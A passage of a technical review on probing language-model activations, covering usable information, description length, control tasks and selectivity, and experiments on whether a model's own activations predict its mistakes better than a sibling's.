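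Whether two models' activations hold equal information also depends on the score. A linear rule that answers "1" whenever *a* + *b* exceeds one half is right for three of the four combinations, or 75% of reviews. The logistic regression still gains nothing, because its loss penalises confident mistakes, and the fourth combination increases the loss by at least as much as the other three reduce it. Researchers can therefore disagree about the same pair of models if one equates the accuracy of the best linear rule and the other equates usable information.

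Now let B store *a* as well. Its activation determines everything that A's does, and vice versa, so no label can separate them by mutual information. A logistic regression gets the following amounts of usable information, in bits:

| Label | A stores *a* and *b* | B stores *a* and *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *a* XOR *b* | 0 | 1 |

Model A's activations can be the better source for one label and model B's for another. A researcher who has equated the two models on one property therefore can't assume they are equal on the next, and has to repeat the measurement for every question they ask the reader model.

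Even for a single label, two models can have equal totals but hold the answer for different texts. The label might be easy to extract from A's activations in reviews of cafés and from B's in reviews of hotels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses a stricter condition, under which two representations are equal for a label and a class of predictors only if adding either one to the other provides no further usable information. A and B would fail this test because adding B's activations to A's would help with the hotel reviews. Researchers can also look at single texts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version of usable information that assigns a number of bits to each text and label. The number is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input.

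### Counting effort and prior knowledge

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the class, however many examples are needed to find that predictor. A's and B's activations can therefore score the same even if a probe learns the property from a few hundred of A's but needs many thousands of B's. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating a probe as a way to compress labels.

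In their online code, a sender knows the activations and labels, and a receiver knows only the activations. The sender transmits the first block of *t*₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, where a label costs −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to it. They retrain after each block until they reach the end of the data. The description length is the total cost:

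*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their activations)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A property that the probe learns early makes for a short code. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe itself. It adds the cost of specifying the probe's weights, relative to a distribution agreed in advance, to the cost of the labels. A probe that needs many precisely set weights has a long code even if it predicts well.

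They tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model with one layer of fixed word vectors below two contextual layers. Probes for part of speech reached 97.5% accuracy on the first contextual layer and 97.3% on the second, and a different random seed could reverse the order. The online code was 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, and this order held across five seeds. The variational code was 85 kilobits for the first and 103 for the second. Matching two sources on probe accuracy alone could therefore leave one of them harder to learn from, with a code about 20% longer.

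That difference could matter for a trained reader, which also learns from a limited number of activations. In a reader-fixed experiment, the reader could do worse on one source simply because that source has a longer description length. Description length is less closely tied to an untrained reader's performance, because that reader learns from no examples of either source.

Conditional probing deals with a different problem, which is that some of the answer may be available without the activation. Hewitt and colleagues choose a baseline *W*, such as the identity of the current word, and train one probe on the baseline joined to the activation and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. Subtracting the second probe's performance from the first's estimates

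*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y* | *W*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *W*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *W*, *Z*)

Conditional probing differs from the simpler practice of probing the activation and the baseline separately and subtracting the results, which lowers an activation's score for lacking information the baseline already supplies. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits more than the word vectors and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap between the layers had come from information about the word itself. If the baseline is the sibling's activation, running conditional probing in both directions tests Almudévar and Ortega's stricter condition.

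Conditional gains are harder to compare when the data differ. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain, measured as variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the most that could be gained from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The models captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop does not indicate a worse representation.

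The available gain is the same for A and B when they read the same texts and have the same correct answers. It can differ when the correct answer is whatever the source model would say, because one model's answers may be easier to predict from the text than the other's. In that case, an equal number of bits from each wouldn't mean that their activations expose the answers equally well.

### Which predictors can stand in for a language model?

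The obvious choice for *V* is the reader itself, but it defeats the purpose. Almudévar and Ortega analyse a class made up of one frozen predictor *h*, used either directly on A's activations or after a map *s* from B's activations into A's space. For this class they show that

*I*ᵥ(*Z*_A → *Y* | *Z*_B) = max(0, min over *s* of loss(*h* on *s*(*Z*_B)) − loss(*h* on *Z*_A))

If *h* is reader A and *s* is an alignment map, the right-hand side is A's reader-fixed self-advantage after the best available alignment. It is measured as a difference in loss, with negative values set to zero. Equating usable information in this sense would make this self-advantage zero, whatever its cause.

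At the opposite extreme, if the class includes all functions, any two lossless encodings count as equal, so the class controls for nothing. A useful class lies between these extremes, and the researcher has to choose it independently of the self-advantage under test.

A good argument for linear probes is that they approximate what a model component can pick up in one step, since attention heads and feed-forward networks begin by multiplying the (rescaled) residual vector by a matrix. But a language model that receives an activation at an early layer can process it through many more layers, and could compute an XOR that a linear probe would miss. The probe, however, has the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples of a single question, whereas a reader has to handle whatever question it gets. Readers can also miss content that simpler methods recover, as Qwen3-8B did when the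 lookup of training directions beat it, so a researcher can't assume that either a linear probe or a language model extracts everything the other can.

Even two linear predictors can recover different amounts of information from the same vector. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a linear probe trained at each layer with the model's own unembedding, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. The unembedding is applied without fitting. Where the trained probe does better, the vector contains information that the unembedding doesn't recover at that layer. An untrained reader such as SelfIE is more like the unembedding, because it hasn't been fitted to the property in question.

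Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of class as a hypothesis about how a model stores the property, and they decline to name a correct one. One option they list, using several classes of increasing power, suits self-reading best. A researcher could fit linear probes, one-hidden-layer probes and deeper probes to both models, with the same texts and number of examples. If A and B provide equal usable information at every level, ease of extraction is unlikely to explain any remaining self-advantage. If they differ for linear probes but agree for deeper ones, as in the restaurant example, the interpretation depends on which probes the reader resembles.

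A third language model, unrelated to A and B, could help to settle that. The researcher would have it try to read many properties from both models' activations, then check which class of probes best predicts where it succeeds. The third model would need a separate alignment map for each source, trained on equal amounts of data, because otherwise a poor fit with one model's coordinates would be mistaken for information that is hard to extract.

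## What do control tasks and selectivity add to probe accuracy?

A probe can predict a property accurately without relying on how the model represents that property. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word behind an activation can simply memorise that word's usual part of speech. If a probe does equally well on the activations of model A and its sibling B, it may be using memorised words for one model and grammatical context for the other. Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They were designed to evaluate probes, and using them to compare two models takes some care because raw accuracy and selectivity, which corrects accuracy for memorisation, can favour different models.

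### How a control task works

The method comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with 45 tags. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every distinct word one tag at random, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data.
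2. Relabel the sentences so that every occurrence of a word carries its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract this probe's accuracy on new sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

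In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it in every sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, grammar doesn't help predict them, and the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall its label. A probe that learns to do this will also label those words correctly in new sentences. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

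The second example is dependency prediction, in which the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo, the older language model from the previous section. They compared linear probes with small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words. The table gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order.

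| Probe | Part of speech | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, tuned for selectivity | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe with a single hidden layer is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. The larger probe can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its higher accuracy is poor evidence that it extracts more grammatical information. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. With dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, selectivity was only 4.1.

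Dependencies present a harder choice. The probe with one hidden layer beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points but has no selectivity left, and restoring some by penalising large weights cost 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some of ELMo's syntactic information, which could justify a less selective probe. (Their text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but according to their table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

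Selectivity doesn't measure how much information an activation contains. A probe on ELMo that finds the right word 92.3% of the time has a selectivity of −0.7, but it would be wrong to conclude that ELMo encodes no syntax. If an activation exposes both the property and the identity of the word, a powerful probe will do well on both the probing task and the control task, so its selectivity will be low. Barez and colleagues therefore take high selectivity as evidence that a model encodes the property, whereas low selectivity doesn't settle whether it does.

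### When accuracy and selectivity favour different sources

Hewitt and Liang also used the same probes on different vectors, as a comparison between siblings does. The vectors came from ELMo's two contextual layers and from a network with random weights applied to ELMo's fixed word vectors. The control accuracies below are calculated from their accuracy and selectivity figures.

| Vectors | Linear probe: real / control / selectivity | One hidden layer: real / control / selectivity |
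|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, a probe can more easily recognise the word and use it as a clue to its part of speech. The untrained network, which has learned nothing about grammar from context, comes within 0.3 points of layer 2's accuracy, but its selectivity is 10.8 points lower. The pattern is weaker for dependencies, where the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, although the paper's text describes layer 2 as more selective on both tasks.

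Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using description length, the measure of learning effort introduced in the previous section. On layer 1, their probe got 91.9% of the random tags right, about 6 points below its accuracy on the real tags, but the online code for the random tags was 515 kilobits, more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. On the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), presumably because those vectors identify the word but lack the context needed to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The random tags still had the longer code, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags.

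With description length, the ranking of the two layers still depends on whether the control task is taken into account. The real tags have a shorter code on layer 1, but the gap between random and real tags is larger on layer 2 (602 kilobits, compared with 419). A researcher who wants to match two sources still has to choose which of these quantities to match.

The same problem arises with siblings. Suppose, with invented figures, that probes give the following results:

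| Source | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| B | 84% | 58% | 26 |

A is ahead by 6 points in accuracy, and B is ahead by 6 in selectivity. A researcher would equalise accuracy by replacing some test items with ones that are harder to decode from A or easier to decode from B. Equalising selectivity would require making A more selective or B less so, which would result in a different set of items. The two sets could give different self-advantages.

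Matching on selectivity alone would be a mistake, since 90 − 70 and 60 − 40 both give 20, but a reader would probably do much better on the first source. Matching on accuracy alone is better, but it can still favour one source. Suppose both sources reach 87% on the real task, while control accuracy is 70% for A and 58% for B. The word is then easier to recognise from A's vectors, and a language model can use this more effectively than a probe because it has already learned how English words are normally used. The reader might do better on A for this reason alone. It is safest to match real accuracy and control accuracy separately, which also makes selectivity equal, though this will usually leave fewer items to test the readers on.

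Selectivity also takes more data to estimate precisely, because each value is the difference between two estimated accuracies. If each accuracy in the invented example came from 1,000 independent test items, the standard error of the difference between A and B would be about 1.5 points for accuracy and 2.6 for selectivity.

### Objections to random labels

Pimentel and colleagues reject both requirements of a control task, that each word has a single label and that the labels are random. Giving each word a single label removes ambiguity, so "love" cannot be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Combined with random labels, this makes the task look little like natural language. The best solution is also trivial, a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes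 that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also memorise words when they learn a language, and they recommend the most accurate probe available.

This is a good argument against using selectivity to choose a probe, but it is weaker when one kind of probe is applied to two sources. The lookup table is then the same for both, so differences in control accuracy show how easily the probe can find the right entry from each model's vectors. The task's triviality helps here, because the accuracy reflects little else.

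As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which change the activation and leave the labels alone. A control function *c* replaces each activation *Z* with a fixed vector for the word, so that the context is gone. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = *I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *I*(*Y*; *c*(*Z*))

The gain is estimated as the loss of a probe trained on the replacement vectors minus the loss of a probe trained on the originals. For English parts of speech, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT, 0.39 with fastText word vectors and 0.64 with vectors that only indicate which word it is. BERT's gain is therefore 0.16 bits with fastText as the control function and 0.41 bits with the word-identity vectors. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, BERT gained over fastText in all eleven languages, with the largest gain, 0.55 bits,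 in English.

A control function can't help to choose between two siblings, however. If A and B read the same text, replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word gives the same vectors for both, and the baseline cancels. Writing *H* for the probe's loss:

gain(A) − gain(B) = [*H*(*Y* | *c*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*_A)] − [*H*(*Y* | *c*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*_B)] = *H*(*Y* | *Z*_B) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*_A)

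When two models are compared by their gains over the same control function, the control term cancels, leaving the difference between their ordinary probe losses. A control function can show that a model's activations give the probe more information than the word alone, but it can't change which model scores higher. Control accuracy doesn't cancel, because the control probe learns the random labels from each model's own vectors.

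Pimentel and colleagues also deny that there is a real difference between a representation encoding a task and a probe learning it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting a probe's loss into three terms:

loss = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z*) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the activation is informative or because the probe fits well. But if two siblings encode the same text without losing information, *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is the same for both, as the previous section explained, so any difference in loss comes from the KL term. That difference reflects how well this class of probe, with this amount of data, fits each model's vectors, and no part of it can be attributed to the representations alone.

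Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, apart from constant terms. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the word determines the label and the activation encodes the word. The experiment also gives little support for equivalence. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion have similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. In practice, selectivity and gain would often favour different probes.

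Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a different objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They question the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. They ran the part-of-speech task and its control on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which keeps GPT-2's weights frozen and trains a prefix of 200 vectors to make the model itself output the tag. The table gives accuracy on the real and random tags.

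| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control | Random weights: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods on the copy with random weights, by 67 points for prompting, so it doesn't depend on the probe alone. Selectivity and random weights also give opposite results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself, but it learns the least by itself on the random copy.

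With the probe held fixed, control accuracy varies with the source, as it did between ELMo's layers. That makes it useful for comparing two sources, but it is a serious problem for anyone who treats control accuracy as a fixed property of a probe. Prompting memorised random labels better than either probe, and it is also the method most like a trained reader, because a language model produces the answer. A reader fine-tuned on thousands of activations might memorise them even better.

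### Control labels for larger models

Researchers still use selectivity on newer models, sometimes to compare closely related ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines linear decodability as selectivity. The team probes every layer of two open sibling models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 checkpoints during training, and trains new control probes for each checkpoint with three random seeds. They also extend control tasks beyond single words to properties of two or three consecutive tokens, giving each distinct pair or triple its own random label.

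*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) covers seven related models, including XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages, and AfroXLMR, a version of it adapted to African languages. Aduah and Meyer conclude that the adaptation added linguistic knowledge, because AfroXLMR had higher part-of-speech selectivity. But they couldn't use a control task for news topics or for names of people and places. A control task labels single words, whereas a topic belongs to a whole article and a name can span several words. For both, they used untrained networks as the baseline instead. This limitation matters for self-reading, because questions to a reader are often about the text as a whole.

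Some recent control tasks use random labels that a probe can't learn. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, and control accuracy stays at chance, between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes/no task. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random letter from A to D and compares selectivity across five variants of a vision-language model. If no question appears in both the training and the test data, a probe can't learn anything useful from the random letters. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so it ranks the sources exactly as accuracy does. This kind of control can catch mistakes, such as test items leaking into training, but it doesn't show whether one source is easier to memorise from.

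Showing that requires attaching each random label to something that recurs. For questions about whole texts, this could be a subject that several texts share. With restaurant reviews, for example, one could give each restaurant a random label and split its reviews between training and test. The control probe would then have to recognise the restaurant from a single activation. This suggestion would need testing, and it only works if the data contain several texts about each subject.

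### Fair probes for two sources

A fair comparison of A and B uses the same texts, token positions, random labels, class of probe and number of training examples for both. Each source still needs its own trained probe, because a probe trained on one model can do poorly on another. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on activations from the larger GPT-2-Medium, where a probe trained on that model's own activations scored 0.68 and chance is 0.50. Transfer in the other direction was at chance, and transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored 0.44 to 0.48. A transferred probe mostly tests whether two models share coordinates, and a difference in coordinates could explain a self-advantage even if the information content were equal.

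The probes for A and B also need the same tuning budget. Shrinking the hidden layer of Hewitt and Liang's probe raised its selectivity by 12 points with almost no change in accuracy, more than twice the difference between ELMo's layers. Tuning the probes more thoroughly for A than for B could accidentally produce a difference of that size. The best settings may differ between sources, so giving each source the same number of trials and rule for choosing the best settings is fairer than imposing one setting on both.

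Training time also affects the result. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones for a probe on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They stopped the control probe after as many updates as the real one had needed. Random labels usually take longer to learn, as Voita and Titov's code lengths suggest, so the control probe might have memorised more with further training. Training both kinds of probe until they stop improving would show whether A's lead on control labels comes from faster learning or higher final accuracy.

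The scale of the activations can also bias the comparison. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, and a source with small activations needs larger weights to make the same predictions. Standardising each entry separately for each source, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes most of this difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, standardise their vectors before probing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also keep all activations from the same question in the same split, so that no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning it has partly seen in training.

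Mehrafarin and Konstas label each activation by whether it leads the model to the right answer when they insert it into another run. On average, this was true of 17% of activations for Llama and 28% for Qwen. When labels depend on which model the activations come from, as they do for many questions about a model itself, a probe can reach a different accuracy on each model just by giving the more common answer, and a single set of random labels can't match both distributions. They score the probe on how well it ranks the activations, which is insensitive to these proportions. Another option is to sample the items so that each answer is equally common for both models before drawing the random labels.

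Siblings of different sizes often have activations of different widths, which gives their probes different capacities to memorise. A linear probe for *K* labels has *K* × (*d* + 1) parameters when the vectors have *d* entries, so doubling the width nearly doubles that capacity. Both sets of vectors can be projected to a common dimension, but the projection can discard information the probe needs. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, regardless of the labels. When *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used it to reduce 10,752 features to 128, only 52.7% of the variance remained. *The Confidence Manifold* found that a projection chosen using the labels worked better than one chosen without them in all eleven models it tested.

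*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) learns the projection together with the probe and looks for the smallest dimension at which accuracy is about as high as on the full vectors. When comparing two models, a sensible common dimension would be one where both are close to their full accuracy. The learned projection still has more weights for the wider model, so this only partly equalises capacity. A fixed random projection has no trained weights but may lose more information about the property. Researchers should therefore report the comparison before and after projecting, and treat the result as unsettled if the order of the two models changes. Siblings of the same width, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, don't need this step.

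Finally, one set of random labels may happen to suit one source better. *Refit the Probe* uses ten permutations, which reduces this risk. Ten draws also give a rough control accuracy for each item, instead of a single right or wrong result. A researcher can use these rates for matching, by selecting items on which A and B are similar.

### A control task for the reader

Even a fair comparison of probes doesn't show what a reader does with the same vectors. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a verbalizer listed the words that its explanation claimed were in the text, and between 44% and 63% of them were. A new probe that found the same share of the text's words was right about 80% of the time. A probe's control accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how much the reader memorises.

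Published checks on readers mostly look for other problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives its oracle activations from unrelated prompts, such as sums, to see how often it reports the hidden concept anyway. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests an oracle on three kinds of question absent from its training. The oracle scores between 84% and 93%, where chance is 50%, which suggests it learned to read activations in general, but the test doesn't compare two sources.

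The closest published experiment to a reader control task is one by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues that used shuffled facts about people. They trained the source on the shuffled version, but the trained reader named the country from the original version 94% of the time. They conclude that the answers may come from the reader and not from the activations. In this experiment the source learned the random associations, whereas a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense would have the reader learn random labels.

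No published study appears to have done this, so this design is a proposal. The researcher picks words that occur in many texts and gives each word a random group number. Two copies of reader A, with the same starting weights, learn to answer "Which group does this belong to?", one from A's activations and the other from B's. Another two copies learn the real question in the same way. All four get the same number of examples, training steps and added weights, and the test uses the same words in new texts. Since the researcher draws the group numbers after both original models have finished training, neither model can have learned them beforehand.

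Suppose that reader A gets 88% of the real questions right on its own activations and 80% on B's. The control could then turn out in either of these ways (all figures are invented):

| Task | A reads A | A reads B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real question | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Random labels, first outcome | 72% | 64% | 8 |
| Random labels, second outcome | 66% | 66% | 0 |

In the first outcome, A also learns arbitrary labels more easily from its own vectors, so its advantage on the real question needn't be specific to the property. Training probes on the same random labels would help to explain the advantage. If the probes also do better on A's vectors, the words are easier to recognise from those vectors. If they do equally well on both models' vectors, the advantage more likely comes from the reader being better suited to its own coordinates. In the second outcome, memorisation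 doesn't explain the 8 points, though the property itself could still be easier to decode from A's vectors.

The two gaps shouldn't just be subtracted, because 8 points between 80% and 88% may be harder to gain than 8 points between 64% and 72%. The first outcome also doesn't disprove privileged access. A model might have privileged access to everything in its own activations, including which word it has just read, and that would help it with random labels too. The control can only show whether the advantage is specific to the property being tested.

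Running the control with different amounts of training data would also help interpret the learning curves of Li, Guo and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B needed far fewer examples than Qwen3-8B to read Llama's features. If Llama had a similar advantage with random labels, Qwen's unfamiliarity with Llama's coordinates would be enough to explain why it learned more slowly. The control is no use for untrained methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, because their readers never learn any labels.

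## How much can be predicted without the model's own activations?

A language model's chance of getting a trivia question right depends partly on how obscure the question is, and any model that processes the question can detect that. A reader that seems to find an answer in one model's activations might have done just as well using a sibling's activations, the text, or what it had already learned in training. Several experiments have tested these substitutes, and they often work about as well as the model's own activations.

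### Predicting one model's mistakes from another's activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain information about its own future mistakes that other models' activations lack. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three datasets of factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics (MATH and GSM1K), and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained probes on the activation at the question's last token to predict whether the answer would be right.

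For each answering model, one probe was trained on its own activations and others on the activations of the other models, which had processed the same question. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that represents texts as vectors, served as another outside source. The label, such as whether Llama answers correctly, stayed the same across these probes, so only the source of the activations changed. Each probe was fitted to its own source, so unfamiliar coordinates can't have put the outside models at a disadvantage.

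The main probes are logistic regressions on standardised activations from every fifth layer, with ten-fold cross-validation. Each probe is scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Ashuach and colleagues think of each activation as having a public and a private part. The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its topic, and the private part holds internal states, such as whether the model has retrieved the answer from memory. This split is an assumption behind the experiment, since the probes don't separate the two parts. Usable information may be private in this sense, but Shannon information can't be, because any lossless encoding of the same question would carry it.

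On the full test sets, the models' own activations had little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues report each model's lead over the best outside model in a version of their results that includes the larger Qwen3-32B. On the factual datasets, Gemma leads by 0.017 to 0.021, while the other three models range from 0.002 ahead to 0.014 behind. On GSM1K, all four trail by 0.011 to 0.025.

Gemma's lead may not reflect self-knowledge, because its activations were also good at predicting the other models. Among the three original models, they were the best source in seven of the nine combinations of answering model and factual dataset, and in all nine when the probes had a hidden layer. (Ashuach and colleagues describe these as outside predictions, but Gemma is an outside source in only six of the nine, so the count presumably includes Gemma predicting itself.) The simplest explanation is that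 Gemma represents the difficulty of questions better than the others do. A source that predicts every model well will also predict itself well, and a researcher who tested Gemma only on itself would mistake this for introspection.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using a language model as the predictor. After training on many models' correct and incorrect answers, it predicted other models' correctness as accurately as its own, and it outperformed models trained to predict only their own correctness.

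### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues doubt that the full test sets can settle the matter, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma will be right, a probe can use that to predict whether Llama will be. A perfect predictor of Gemma's success would be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, even with no information specific to Llama.

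To remove the stand-in, they scored the probes only on questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. This left between 1,588 and 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, depending on the pair. They reused the probes trained on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have detected whether the outside model would succeed and predicted the opposite.

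On these disagreement subsets, a model's own activations significantly outperformed every outside source in all nine factual combinations, with both kinds of probe. In mathematics they still had no advantage. The next table shows the factual results with Qwen3-32B included, averaged over layers. Each cell gives the lead of the model's own activations, followed by the AUC of the best outside model, and an asterisk marks a significant lead. The paper reports each lead both in AUC and as a share of the outside model's distance from a perfect score. The outside AUCs here are calculated from those two figures and are accurate to within about 0.025.

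| Answering model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 / 0.55 | 0.034* / 0.50 | 0.025* / 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* / 0.50 | 0.018* / 0.49 | 0.020* / 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 / 0.50 | 0.015* / 0.56 | 0.015* / 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 / – | 0.022* / 0.46 | 0.015* / 0.53 |

The factual advantage remains with the larger model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on Mintaka only Llama's lead is still significant. The leads are mostly larger when each source is read at its best layer, up to 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. The significance tests compare the ten cross-validation folds, whose training sets overlap, so they probably overstate certainty somewhat.

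The advantage also depends on depth. On factual questions it is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and grows towards the end of the network. On MATH it stays near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it is mostly negative. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a factual answer depends on what a particular model has memorised and retrieves as it processes the question, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which is available to any model.

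In a further control, which fits that account, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran the answering model on this list, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore seems to come from how familiar the model is with the people and things mentioned.

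### Does selecting disagreements create the advantage?

Questions on which the models disagree are often borderline cases, and the activations they produce might differ from the rest in a way that happens to help a model's own probe. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a shift in the data should hurt all the probes about equally, but the outside probes get much worse while the model's own probe keeps an advantage.

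Their figures don't show much of a contrast. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best outside AUC falls from about 0.73 on the full test set to 0.50 on disagreements, and the AUC from Gemma's own activations falls from 0.75 to 0.53. Both drop by more than 0.2, and the drops differ by less than 0.02. On the same dataset, the AUC on disagreements is about 0.50 from Llama's own activations and about 0.49 from Qwen3-32B's. Both models' own activations have a significant lead over the outside sources, but on disagreements they predict the model's success no better than chance.

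Selecting questions by their labels also puts the outside source at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations carry a signal about whether Gemma will be right, a probe trained on all questions to predict Llama's success will use it, because the two models usually succeed together. On the disagreement subset, however, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so the signal pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. Suppose this lowers the outside AUC to 0.45, while Llama's own activations carry nothing useful about these questions and score 0.50. Llama would then appear to have 0.05 of self-knowledge, although only Gemma has any in this example.

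The disagreement results would be hard to explain if no model's activations carried a signal about its own success, since there would be nothing to reverse. But these results don't show that each model has such a signal, or how strong it is. The layer curves are also ambiguous, because a signal in Gemma's activations about its own success would presumably strengthen with depth too.

Conditional probing with the outside model's activations as the baseline would avoid this problem, because the researcher could score the probes on all the questions. It would also suit siblings better, because they probably agree more often than models from three different families and so leave fewer disagreements to score.

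### Answering from the text

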